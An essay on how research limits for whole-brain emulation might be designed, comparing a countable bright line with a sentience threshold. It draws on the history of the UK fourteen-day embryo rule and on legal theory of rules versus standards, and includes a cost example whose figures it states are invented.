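# Bright lines and sentience thresholds as limits on brain emulation research

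## The fourteen-day rule, brain emulation and what a research gate does

Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the program does what the brain does. Nobody has yet done it for a human being. If such a copy could feel pain, experiments on it could cause suffering, possibly without the laboratory knowing. One safeguard is a research gate, a point at which a project must stop or may continue only after review or permission. The gate could be set at a line that is easy to check, such as a count of neurons, or it could follow the best account of when feeling begins, which is closer to what people worry about but much harder to apply.

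Since 1991, embryo researchers in the United Kingdom have worked under a checkable gate that forbids them to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. Most countries that permit embryo research have adopted much the same limit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. This section starts with the fourteen-day rule because no other limit of this kind has as full a record.

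### The rule as UK law has it

An embryo begins at fertilisation, when a sperm enters an egg. About a week later it starts to attach itself to the wall of the womb (implantation), which an embryo in a dish cannot do. At about day 15 a furrow called the primitive streak appears and marks the future axis of the body. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law, writes in his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) that early neural development begins at about day 17, and that the beginnings of a central nervous system appear at about days 22 to 23. These are dates for the formation of tissue, and feeling needs working circuits, not merely the cells that will one day form them.

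Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires a licence for creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body, with a few narrow exceptions. No licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The next subsection treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of fourteen days, counting the day on which the process of creating the embryo began as day one and excluding any time in storage. A laboratory that mixes sperm and egg on 1 March must therefore stop keeping or using the embryo by the end of 14 March, unless it freezes the embryo before then, which pauses the count.

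Because the law treats the streak as having appeared "not later than" fourteen days, a researcher whose embryo is developing slowly cannot argue on day 16 that no streak has formed. But if a streak appears on day 13, the embryo has reached the limit that day. The limit is the appearance of the streak, and the count of days is a backstop, which is why Montgomery thinks "primitive streak rule" is the more accurate name.

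Even a limit counted in days needs a definition of day one, and Parliament has had to change that definition. In the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* as first passed, the fourteen days ran from "the day when the gametes are mixed", gametes being sperm and eggs. That wording gives no starting day for an embryo made by cloning, where a nucleus from another cell is put into an egg without any sperm. An amending Act of 2008 introduced the present, broader wording and kept the limit at fourteen days.

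The law's licensing requirement protects every human embryo from the start, so the fourteen-day rule does not mean that an embryo starts to matter on day 15. The rule came from a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) notes that the committee expressly denied that an embryo goes from having no moral status to having some on that day. The committee chose fourteen days for reasons related to individuality and, to a lesser degree, pain.

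### What brain emulation is, and why the question comes early

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", though the words are often used interchangeably. In their sense, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, reproduced at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it had none.

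To emulate a brain, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace which neurons connect to which. They then build a computer model based on this wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

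Whether any program could feel anything is disputed. Computational functionalism holds that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it. If that is right, a good enough emulation of a creature that feels would feel too. If it is wrong, emulations may feel nothing, and a gate would delay research without protecting anyone. The case for a gate requires only that functionalism be plausible enough that ignoring it would be reckless.

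The difficulty will arise before anyone emulates a human being, because animals come first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with a roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, whose nervous systems are small enough to measure thoroughly, and then applying the lessons to mammals. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades off. A mouse emulation would come sooner, and the pain of living mice already matters in law. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, called the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he wrote that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail of an emulated one. That remark is about the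 person doing the pinching. About the animal, Sandberg made only the conditional claim that if an emulated animal brain could suffer, people ought to avoid making it suffer where they can.

Partial and faulty emulations will also come before good ones. "Whole brain" has no standard definition, so Zanichelli and colleagues set their own, at 90% or more of the neurons in the original. This is a sensible measure of completeness, but it would make a poor welfare limit. A team could work for years on a model with 80% of a mouse's neurons, which would not count as a whole-brain emulation, and still have included every circuit that matters for pain. In the same scheme, a model can also meet the minimum conditions for an emulation and still match its original badly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise treat fidelity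 as something that developers must trade off, and they see the technology as raising questions of moral status. A bad copy might feel nothing, or it might be stuck in a state that no healthy animal is ever in, which its makers would have little experience to help them recognise.

The technical literature does not settle where a gate should go. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics and consciousness out of their survey and defer those subjects to others.

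### The five parts of a gate

The fourteen-day rule has five parts, and a legislature could change any one of them without changing the others. People tend to argue instead about whether to keep or scrap the rule as a whole.

| Part | What it settles | In the fourteen-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event closes the gate | The primitive streak appears |
| Measurement | How anyone knows that the event has happened | A count of days, unless the streak shows sooner |
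| Consequence | What the project must then do | Stop, with no exceptions |
| Decision-maker | Who applies the limit to a particular project | The laboratory counts; the regulator licenses and inspects |
| Amendment | How the limit itself can change | Parliament changes the law |

A research gate's trigger is easy to confuse with its measurement. For embryos the two are closely linked, because the primitive streak is visible under a microscope and the calendar predicts it to within a day or so. Warnock liked the calendar because, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." No instrument detects feeling, so a gate triggered by feeling has to measure a proxy, a feature that stands in for it. The gate is then only as good as the link between the proxy and feeling.

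In UK law, keeping an embryo past the fourteen-day limit is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison, and the promise of the research is no defence. Before the limit, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research, considers each project against the purposes that Parliament has approved. Montgomery describes the limit as the boundary between ethical questions that the law treats as closed and those it leaves open. A research gate could instead require a fresh review and let the project continue if the reviewers agree. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many institutions follow where no law applies, replaced its own fourteen-day limit with roughly this kind of review in 2021.

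The HFEA has discretion over embryo research before day fourteen but cannot extend the limit, so lobbying it for an extra week would be pointless. Brain emulation has no such regulator. A gate that relied on judgement would first need a body with the standing to exercise it, whereas a laboratory or funder could apply a countable limit on its own immediately.

Amendment gets the least attention of the five and may matter most over time. The HFEA now recommends that the law extend the limit, but Parliament kept that decision for itself. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics collection, Montgomery writes that any replacement would have to be clear enough to define the regulator's powers, narrow enough to leave Parliament in control, and firm enough that members voting for it can be confident they are agreeing only to what they have been asked to accept.

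That last condition comes from experience. In the debates of 1990, some members raised the prospect of experiments on sentient beings that had not consented. Ministers could reply that the House was not voting on such research, because the strict limit excluded it. No laboratory could then grow an embryo for anything like fourteen days, so the gate did not stop any research at the time, but it let people who were uneasy about later research agree to earlier research.

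### Two kinds of line

A bright line, such as the fourteen-day limit, is a limit whose terms anyone can check without expert or moral judgement. A sentience threshold is a limit set at the point where evidence or theory indicates that sentience begins or becomes likely. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain.

Traffic law has the same contrast. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright line because the driver's speedometer and the police camera agree on whether a car exceeded it, unless a device is faulty. But the limit is over-inclusive, since it forbids harmless cases like a careful driver doing 35 on an empty road at dawn, and under-inclusive, since it allows somebody to do 29 on ice outside a school. The rule "drive safely" avoids both faults in principle, because it forbids all dangerous driving and nothing else. However, two honest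 police officers can disagree about whether the same car broke that rule, and the driver may learn what it required only after a crash.

Many rules fall between these. "Drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see to be clear" takes some judgement, though less than "drive safely", and it tracks the danger better than a fixed number does. Limits on embryo research also vary in how much judgement they take. A fourteen-day limit can be checked with a calendar, while identifying the primitive streak takes a microscope and someone who knows what to look for. Identifying the beginnings of a nervous system takes more expertise, and some agreement about what counts as a beginning. At the far end is activity showing that the embryo could feel pain, which the Warnock committee considered but nobody in 1984 could date. The UK rule combines two of these limits, with the streak as its trigger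 and the count of days to make it enforceable.

Anyone who defends a sentience threshold is making a claim about when feeling starts, which new evidence could disprove. Supporters of a bright line need to agree only on the number. Montgomery points out that legislators may back the same limit for independent and even incompatible reasons, provided it doesn't look arbitrary. Concern about sentience can be one of those reasons, but the person applying the limit doesn't have to detect sentience.

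Counting days works for embryos because they pass through the same stages in the same order at roughly the same pace, so an embryo's age is a fair guide to its stage. Time is not a similar guide for a brain emulation, because its makers can first run it at whatever degree of completeness their scan and model allow, and one second of simulated brain activity may take a moment on one computer and an hour on another. A bright line for brain emulation will need a different measure, and a reason to believe that this measure tracks the capacity to suffer.

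## Why the Warnock committee chose fourteen days

Five years before the Warnock committee reported, the US Ethics Advisory Board had chosen the same fourteen-day limit for a different reason. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, until the board had advised on it. The board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) accepted such research on several conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation, because the board judged that implantation is normally complete by then.

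The board gave no argument for that condition in its conclusions. It noted that many embryos die naturally (by one estimate, only 37% of fertilised eggs survive to birth, with heavy losses in the first two weeks), but it used this to excuse some loss of embryos in treating infertility, not to justify day fourteen. The nearest thing to a reason is in its advisers' submissions. The theologian Charles Curran held that truly human life is present two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation, and that experiments beyond then raise insurmountable ethical problems.

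Another adviser, the philosopher Samuel Gorovitz, wanted to protect the embryo or fetus from the point at which it has even primitive sentience. The Ethics Advisory Board noted that if this meant responding to sensory stimuli, protection would begin at about the eighth or tenth week. Gorovitz would have stopped research much sooner, close to the point where cells begin to differentiate. So in 1979 the board had a proposal for a sentience threshold with a safety margin, which left several weeks between the limit on research and the point where harm may begin.

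### The limits on offer in 1984

The British committee had sixteen members, and only a few of them knew much embryology. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs how the committee worked from newly opened government files. The committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 discussing whether to allow experiments on embryos, and on what conditions. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist, did more than any other member to explain the science. She wrote a discussion paper for that meeting, but nobody has found it, so part of the reasoning is missing. Franklin argues that embryology offered several landmarks and that the committee could have built a different law on a different one.

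Chapter 11 of the committee's report records the main candidates, which Montgomery summarises in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics collection.

| Limit | Ground for it |
|---|---|
| End of implantation | In a pregnancy, the embryo has by then attached itself to the womb |
| Fourteen days | The primitive streak, which the committee took as the start of an individual, has not yet formed |
| Seventeen days | Early neural development begins |
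| First working of the nervous system, less a few days | The embryo cannot yet feel pain |

The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of seventeen days. Implantation ends just before the primitive streak appears, so people who cared about either event could support a limit of fourteen days. However, implantation is a strange marker for research, because an embryo in a dish does not implant and the date is based only on pregnancy.

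The Warnock committee wrote that "biologically there is no single identifiable stage" beyond which nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory. It added that the public was anxious and that a precise decision would reassure people.

### Why the committee did not use pain

A limit based on the nervous system would have required finding the earliest day on which an embryo's nervous activity showed it could feel pain, subtracting a few days in case of error, and writing the result into law. This was the natural limit for anyone who judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, attributed that outlook to Robert Edwards, an IVF pioneer. On his view, research on embryos is right if they certainly feel nothing and it helps other people.

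One difficulty was that the committee could date the first neural tissue but not the first activity that would show pain. Subtracting a few days from day 22, when the central nervous system begins to appear, gives a limit close to the Royal College's seventeen days.

But feeling comes long after the first neural tissue. A lawyer wrote in a commentary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, that even after 24 days nothing exists in the embryo that could know, feel or suffer. *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (Blackshaw and Rodger, 2021) cites a recent argument that some kind of pain may be possible from about twelve weeks, rather than from twenty-four as previously estimated. A sentience threshold set a few days before the first possible pain would therefore have fallen at eleven weeks or later, and would have allowed far more research than the committee's limit.

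Warnock's main practical objection was that a limit based on the embryo's stage or its capacity for pain might be open to dispute, while a limit in days is "a simple matter of counting", as she wrote in a passage from the 1985 edition of the report quoted in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics collection. This is a good argument against testing each embryo for pain, but not against using the science of pain to set a fixed number of days in law, since seventeen days, or seventy, are as easy to count as fourteen. The need for certainty therefore explains why the committee stated its limit in days, but not why it chose fourteen.

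Warnock also had a moral objection to permitting research just because it caused no pain. Under that rule, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, and she thought no one would find that tolerable. She added that destroying an embryo is surely a harm, if anything is, even if the embryo feels nothing. Edwards could have replied that other people's discomfort is a poor reason to forbid painless research. Still, her example shows that suffering was never the public's only concern about embryos.

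Suffering is a larger part of the worry about brain emulation than about embryo research, so the anaesthetic objection is weaker here. If a laboratory could show that it had disabled pain and distress in an emulated mouse, much of the case for stopping the experiment would disappear. Someone who objected to creating and deleting such a creature at all would not be persuaded, just as Warnock was not persuaded by the idea of anaesthetising the embryo.

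It is unclear how much concern about pain influenced the choice of fourteen days. Montgomery finds no explicit appeal to pain in the report's argument for that number. But according to the Progress Educational Trust, Warnock told a conference in December 2016 that the members had known there was no spinal cord or nervous system before the primitive streak, and so no risk of suffering. Both accounts can be true if the members welcomed the protection against pain but did not base their argument on it. Day fourteen is about ten weeks before the earliest estimate of when pain becomes possible.

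### The argument from individuality

The committee's stated reason for the limit was individuality. Until the primitive streak forms, an embryo can still split into identical twins. The number of streaks normally matches the number of bodies that will develop. Before that stage, the argument goes, it is not settled whether the embryo will become one person or two, so there is no particular individual whom research could wrong. A fourteen-day limit ends research just before the streak forms.

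The philosopher Ingmar Persson has given a fuller version, which Charlotte Elves and Sheelagh McGuinness summarise in their background paper for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The early ball of cells gives rise to the placenta and the amniotic sac as well as the fetus, so it is not just a younger fetus. Once the streak has formed, there is something that can itself grow into a human being, much as a small child can grow to be six feet tall. Persson thinks that the value of a person comes from mental powers such as self-consciousness, which an embryo lacks entirely at both five and fifteen days, so he did not conclude that an embryo has this value once the streak forms.

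Blackshaw and Rodger, who want to keep the fourteen-day limit, follow the bioethicist Grant Castelyn in dividing the argument into three claims:

- Twinning stops being possible at about the time the streak forms.
- An embryo that could still become twins is not yet a definite individual.
- An individual that will be the same being as a later person has a special moral status.

The claim about twinning is less certain than it was in 1984. Blackshaw and Rodger cite research suggesting that conjoined twins may, very rarely, arise as late as day 21. By the committee's reasoning, that could justify up to seven more days of research. But Gonzalo Herranz proposed in 2013 that identical twins separate when the fertilised egg first divides. If he is right, the same reasoning would move the limit back almost to fertilisation. There is no conclusive evidence for either Herranz's account or the traditional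 one, so it is unclear where a limit based on twinning should fall.

Even if the committee had the date right, the ability to divide does not prove that something isn't already an individual. A biologist can cut a flatworm into two living worms, but it is one worm until she does. The great majority of embryos never become twins, and Blackshaw and Rodger add that when one does split, the original may survive as one of the pair. They conclude that the committee should arguably have set its limit much earlier, which is awkward because they also defend the current limit.

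The claim about moral status raises a problem, because the importance of the committee's chosen landmark seems to depend on a kind of argument that the majority did not accept. Being an individual does not by itself earn much protection, since a worm is one too. The embryo's individuality seems important because this individual could become a person. But Warnock rejected arguments from potential. She wrote that an embryo becomes a person only if somebody implants it, and that one might as well call an egg a potential person, since it too becomes one if the right things happen to it. In the 1985 edition of the report, she said that the majority had considered what the embryo was at the time, not what it might become.

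A more modest reading of the appeal to individuality is that nothing can have a claim to protection until there is a definite individual to have it, so research before the primitive streak appears wrongs nobody. This reading needs no view about potential. It gives a reason to permit research up to day fourteen, but forbidding it on day fifteen would need a further reason, because an embryo could be an individual and still have no claim strong enough to stop an experiment.

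### Individuality in a dish

The lawyer writing for the Progress Educational Trust thought twinning was an odd basis for such an important law, because no individual will ever develop from an embryo that stays in a laboratory. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma similarly suggests that a research embryo loses the potential to become a human being once it is too old to implant successfully, even though an embryo of the same age in the womb may still have it.

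Blackshaw and Rodger reply that this would permit too much. By the same reasoning, a scientist could experiment on a fetus of twenty weeks that had grown outside the womb, since it too would have no future. And if doctors ever learn to bring a baby to term in an artificial womb, the argument will fail for embryos of every age, including those under fourteen days. Kingma accepts that last point. The Warnock committee had considered artificial wombs but judged them too far off to predict. It answered the fears about them by noting that it was recommending a criminal ban on growing embryos beyond fourteen days.

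Researchers are also partly responsible for a laboratory embryo's lack of a future. They made it, or accepted it from a patient, and decided not to implant it. Some members of the committee thought this made the research worse.

### The members who disagreed

Franklin reports that seven of the sixteen members dissented over embryo research, which made it the most divisive question the committee faced. Members were especially reluctant to let scientists create embryos for research.

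Some members of the committee could not accept that any human embryo, however few cells it had, was morally insignificant. By Warnock's account, they argued that an embryo is potentially a person, so the law should protect it as it protects actual people. Others pointed out that eggs, sperm and early embryos are constantly lost in nature and that nobody mourns most of them. The objectors answered that researchers create these embryos deliberately and then destroy them. Warnock thought the motive, to improve human life, was a good one, but she acknowledged that neither side could persuade the other. She saw the choice as one between limited research and none.

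A member who opposed research even on a two-cell embryo would not have been satisfied by any other number. The choice between ten, fourteen and seventeen days mattered to people who would permit some research and wanted to know where it would stop. Archard, another philosopher in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics collection, argues that Warnock was right to defend the number with both moral and practical reasons, because a policy on a disputed question has to be enforceable and publicly acceptable as well as morally defensible.

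### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Critics often call the fourteen-day limit arbitrary. They may mean that the committee chose the number at random, that a slightly different number would have worked as well, or that nothing morally important happens on that day. Warnock gave a different answer to each complaint.

Warnock (2017) denied that the committee had drawn the number "out of a hat". She wrote that it had picked a point after which, as the members understood it, the embryo develops more quickly towards a fetus with a spinal cord and central nervous system. Chapter 11 of the committee's report supports her account. Each limit discussed there had a reason, and those that the committee could date fell within about a week of one another.

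She admitted in the same article that it might have been another number, "though not very greatly different". Scientists had persuaded her that they could learn a surprising amount from even two or three extra days. The law needed a fixed number of days that everyone could count, whereas a limit set by stage of development would require experts to investigate each disputed case.

Warnock's statements differ on whether anything of moral importance changes at day fourteen. The magazine Prospect quotes the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, as saying that "there really isn't a point at which the embryo becomes special". It also reports that Warnock, at the 2016 conference, made no apology for the lack of a firm intellectual or scientific rationale. But in 1985 Warnock had written that up to fourteen days the embryo "did not count" and that its destruction was not morally significant, a judgement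 she called intuitive and perhaps sentimental. Taken literally, that judgement ties the fourteen-day limit to a moral change, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement in its report that no single biological stage was decisive.

Elves and McGuinness reconcile most of this by reading the committee as holding that an embryo's moral value grows gradually as it develops. At fourteen days the value is still small enough for the benefits of research to outweigh it, and it is not much greater at fifteen. On this reading, the limit marks a point in that gradual growth, and the remark that the embryo "did not count" was an overstatement. Warnock softened it by adding that researchers must still show that each use of a human embryo is essential.

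Warnock clearly admitted that the limit was arbitrary in the sense that a neighbouring number would have served. That is not a defect in a legal limit, because any precise limit on a gradual process is open to the same complaint. Archard compares the voting age. Whatever age a country picks, somebody can say that another would do just as well, but hardly anyone concludes that there should be no voting age. A legislature can reasonably ask for evidence that confines the choice to a narrow range. For embryos, that evidence was the appearance of the primitive streak at about day 15 and the first neural tissue a few days later. Defending a particular neuron count for emulated brains in the same way would first require evidence for a narrow range of counts.

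The committee's reasoning cannot show that an experiment on day fifteen does a serious wrong that the same experiment on day fourteen does not, but a ban can be justified without showing this.

Warnock's admission makes the limit harder to defend against small changes. If sixteen days would have been as good as fourteen, a scientist's request for two more days is reasonable, and so is the next scientist's request for eighteen. Warnock knew this, and in 2017 she still wanted to keep the limit for the time being. She called this position timid and attributed it entirely to politics. She thought that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could stop a slide towards ever longer limits. Nothing in the embryo makes fourteen days a better limit than sixteen, so the limit can be such an obstacle only while Parliament declines to reopen the question.

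## When a countable rule works better than judgement case by case

Warnock's wish to hold the limit at fourteen days makes sense only if a fixed number has advantages even when it isn't exactly right. Lawyers and economists have studied those advantages by comparing rules with standards. A rule sets out in advance what people may not do, while a standard, such as "drive safely" or "do not cause needless suffering", leaves somebody to judge each case, often after the event.

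A bright line is always a rule, but a sentience threshold may be a rule or a standard. "Stop when the emulation may be able to suffer" is a standard. If a regulator turned a theory of sentience into a published checklist, the checklist would be a rule, though few people outside the field could apply it.

### What a rule costs and what it saves

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, asked how precise a law should be. A precise law saves people money on legal advice, but legislators find it harder to agree on one, and it will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should cover.

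Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, shifted attention to timing. Somebody has to work out what the law requires, either before people act or afterwards. A rule is expensive to make because that work comes first. A standard is cheap to write, but everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it means for them, and so does whoever judges them later. The cost of preparing a rule arises once, while the extra cost of using a standard arises in every case. A rule is therefore worth having when

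N × S > F

where N is the number of cases, S is the saving per case in advice, decisions and errors, and F is the extra cost of settling the rule's content in advance. S can be negative. If a rule makes errors so costly that they outweigh its savings on advice and decisions, more cases only make it a worse bargain.

The errors in S include mistakes by people trying to comply. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A researcher working under a standard may have to guess, and learn only later that she guessed wrong. A fairly crude rule can therefore lead to better conduct than a wise standard that nobody could interpret in time.

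Rules are over-inclusive or under-inclusive mostly because they are kept simple. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether the law is a rule or a standard. A speed limit could vary with the road, the hour and the weather, and a court applying "drive safely" could look only at speed. A rule that includes every factor a good judge would consider, weighted as the judge would weight it, is as accurate as the judge.

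This is a better defence of checklists than of bright lines. A bright line has to be simple enough for people to check for themselves, so it is less accurate than a longer rule could be. Simplicity also encourages evasion. When England taxed houses by their windows from 1696, owners bricked windows up. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that such evasion can be a reason to prefer a more complex legal command. A laboratory could evade a limit on the number of neurons in a single program by splitting its model between two connected programs.

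Even a very detailed rule can't include what nobody knew when it was drafted, but a reviewer who applies a standard ten years later can use whatever neuroscientists have learned since.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a government is choosing between a rule and a standard to control emulation projects. Drafting the rule, including research and consultation, would cost £1.5 million more than drafting the standard. Once either is in force, every project needs advice and a decision. The figures here are invented to show how the comparison works.

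| Cost per project | Under the standard | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the laboratory | £30,000 | £5,000 |
| Reaching a decision | £40,000 | £10,000 |
| Total | £70,000 | £15,000 |

The rule saves £55,000 on each project. If its errors cost the same as the standard's, the rule pays for itself from the 28th project, since the £1,485,000 saved on the first 27 falls just short of covering its cost.

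If the rule fits poorly and its errors cost £25,000 more per project than the standard's, the saving falls to £30,000 per project and the rule breaks even only at 50 projects. Suppose instead that the rule fits as well as the standard would if neutral judges applied it, but that laboratories apply the standard to their own work and tend to favour themselves. If this bias makes the standard's errors cost £25,000 more per project, the rule saves £80,000 per project and pays for itself from the 19th project.

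The cost of errors could easily differ by £25,000. One extra chance in a hundred of permitting an experiment that does £2.5 million worth of harm would be enough. Putting a price on suffering is contentious, but a government that spends money to prevent suffering has already set one implicitly. If the harm were ten times as great, the difference would be £250,000 per project. A rule that avoided that extra risk would then be worth its cost from the fifth project onward, and a rule that added it would never be worth its cost, however many projects there were. So if the harm is grave enough, the choice depends mainly on whether serious mistakes would be more common under the rule or under the standard as people apply it, and hardly at all on the savings on lawyers and committees.

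The comparison also assumes the rule lasts. At four projects a year, reaching 28 would take seven years. If new science made the rule obsolete after three years, the government would have spent £1.5 million to save £660,000.

### Few projects, and judges with an interest

Much of this counts against using a rule for brain emulation. Few laboratories could attempt an emulation, so a rule would apply to few cases, which makes the work of drafting it harder to justify. The projects also differ a good deal. One team may model a whole fruit fly and another a piece of mouse brain, and a simple rule that suits the first may be quite wrong for the second. The science is changing fast enough that a rule might need rewriting before it had been used enough to justify drafting it.

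However, counting projects may understate the number of decisions needed. An emulation is software, so a laboratory can copy, alter and rerun it within hours. If every altered version needs a new judgement about whether it could suffer, a single project might produce thousands of cases. No committee could consider them all, but a computer could check each version against a numerical limit before running it.

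The case for a rule is even stronger when the person applying the standard has a stake in the result. Imagine a researcher who has spent five years building an emulated mouse brain and must now decide whether it can feel pain. She must stop if she decides that it may, but otherwise she can continue and publish. Even if she is honest, she may judge wrongly, because the evidence will be ambiguous and she has a strong reason to find the reading that lets her continue more convincing. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) added this kind of self-serving bias to economists' comparison of rules and standards, which had mostly assumed that people weigh evidence without it.

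In ordinary life, the people harmed by bad judgements do much to correct them. A pedestrian hit by a driver who thought he was being careful can sue, and a court with no stake in the matter decides whether the driver was careful. An emulated mouse can't complain. Any signs of distress would appear in data the laboratory holds, and the laboratory could attribute them, perhaps correctly, to a fault in the model.

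It is a serious problem for a standard if no case ever reaches an independent judge. In Kaplow's account, a standard gets its content after people have acted, when somebody judges what they did. Those judgements can guide later cases, so the standard gradually becomes more like a rule. Without independent judgements, each laboratory decides for itself what the standard means.

Outside reviewers would help, but they would still depend on the laboratory for much of their information, and in a small field many qualified reviewers would be friends or rivals of the people running the project. Reviewers can also be too cautious, because they are more likely to be blamed for approving an experiment that causes a scandal than for delaying a harmless one. Brain emulation has no regulator, and so no record of decisions that could show which of these biases would be stronger.

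Laboratories can still act in their own interest under a rule, by lobbying over where the limit goes or skewing the measurements. But the lobbying happens in public, usually before anybody knows whose experiment the limit will stop, and an outsider can repeat a measurement much more easily than a judgement about pain. That seems a good enough reason to prefer a rule wherever the laboratory would otherwise make the judgement itself, even when there are only a few projects. The reason is weaker where an independent body has full access to the model and the expertise to assess it.

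### Why a rule has to bind where its purpose does not apply

Sooner or later a simple limit will stop an experiment that almost everyone agrees is harmless. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has explained why a limit that always gave way in such cases would hardly be a rule.

One of Schauer's examples is a restaurant's rule against dogs, which rests on the generalisation that dogs tend to bother other customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not cover a bear. As DeCew explains in a review of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer does not regard this mismatch as a defect in a rule. The mismatch raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it when a counterexample turns up.

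In conversation, someone who says that dogs are a nuisance in restaurants can immediately add an exception when a friend mentions guide dogs. Schauer (1993), in *The Entrenchment of Generalizations*, contrasts this with an entrenched generalisation, which continues to govern decisions even in cases that it does not fit. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, makes entrenchment the test of whether a rule exists at all. If a restaurant has a "no dogs" sign but the waiter may admit any dog that he thinks will behave, the sign is only a rule of thumb, and the waiter is really applying a standard, which is to keep out animals that annoy people.

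Entrenchment can produce results that look absurd. Schauer cites *United States v. Locke*, a 1985 case about a statute that required people to file certain papers "before December 31". Congress had almost certainly meant to include the last day of the year. The plaintiffs filed on that day, and the Supreme Court held them to the wording.

Schauer's main argument for accepting such results is that allowing exceptions can produce more mistakes than following the rule. Following a rule will produce some bad decisions, but letting people depart from it whenever they think best will produce others, because they will sometimes misjudge. He asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure expected to make six mistakes in a thousand cases to one expected to make ten. Someone who demands an exception for one of the six has shown that the rule is imperfect, but not that a policy of making exceptions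 would produce fewer mistakes.

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so Schauer judges a procedure by how often it goes wrong multiplied by the harm done each time. In brain emulation research, a rule that led to six experiments causing severe pain would be much worse than case-by-case judgement that led to ten needless delays.

He also argues that rules determine who may decide. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress had excellent reasons to think thirty-five would now be better, it would have no authority to apply that age, because it cannot change the Constitution alone. Parliament's limit binds the HFEA in the same way.

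Schauer thinks that whether rules are best depends on the institution, the country and the period. He has some sympathy with the view that people overestimate how often officials get things wrong.

He also observes that a waiter who lets in a guide dog despite a "no dogs" rule seems to take less power on himself than one who stretches the rule to keep out a bear. If regulators feel the same way, they will find it easier to excuse a harmless project over the limit than to stop a painful one under it, even though the limit is meant to stop painful projects. Whoever sets a simple numerical limit on emulations therefore has a reason to set it low and accept that it will stop more harmless work.

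### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the classic attack on this way of thinking in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases, which makes it a useful guide for anyone in a hurry. But he says a person is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship" if they keep the rule after working out the consequences, with perfect faith in the impartiality of the calculation, and knowing that breaking it this time would prevent avoidable misery.

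He compares the rule to a nautical almanac, the book of tables that sailors used for working out their position. If the almanac were right 99% of the time and a longer calculation from the original observations were always right, a navigator who had done the longer calculation would be foolish to follow the almanac instead.

This objection is strong when applied to research. An experiment that a rule stops for no good reason might have led towards a treatment, and the rule's good results on average do not help the patients who go without that treatment.

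Much depends on Smart's condition about impartiality, though, as he says himself. His example is an unhappily married man who is considering divorce. The man will probably exaggerate his own misery and play down the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust the conventional rule than his own judgement. Smart also allows that the navigator might sensibly stick to the almanac if the chance of a mistake in the longer calculation is high enough.

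Much like the husband, a laboratory judging its own emulation has a stake in the answer. It also has no equivalent of the navigator's longer calculation, because no known method settles whether an emulation feels pain. Smart's objection therefore has little force against a rule that restrains an interested party who is guessing, though it would have force against one that overrode an impartial reviewer with good evidence.

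In his own reply, Schauer grants Smart even more. He supposes that it is always rational for a person to do what she thinks best, all things considered, after giving due weight to the value of having rules. But the person who designs the system knows that some researchers will be sure their experiments are harmless, that some of these researchers will be wrong, and that there is no way to tell in advance which. It can therefore be rational for the designer to forbid them all to cross the limit, even if it is rational for one of them to cross it. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority.

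The designer of a rule could punish everyone who crosses the limit, including those who turn out to have been right, but Schauer thinks most societies would find this hard to accept. He suggests instead punishing only those who turn out to have been wrong, but very severely, so that nobody breaks the rule unless they are nearly certain they are right.

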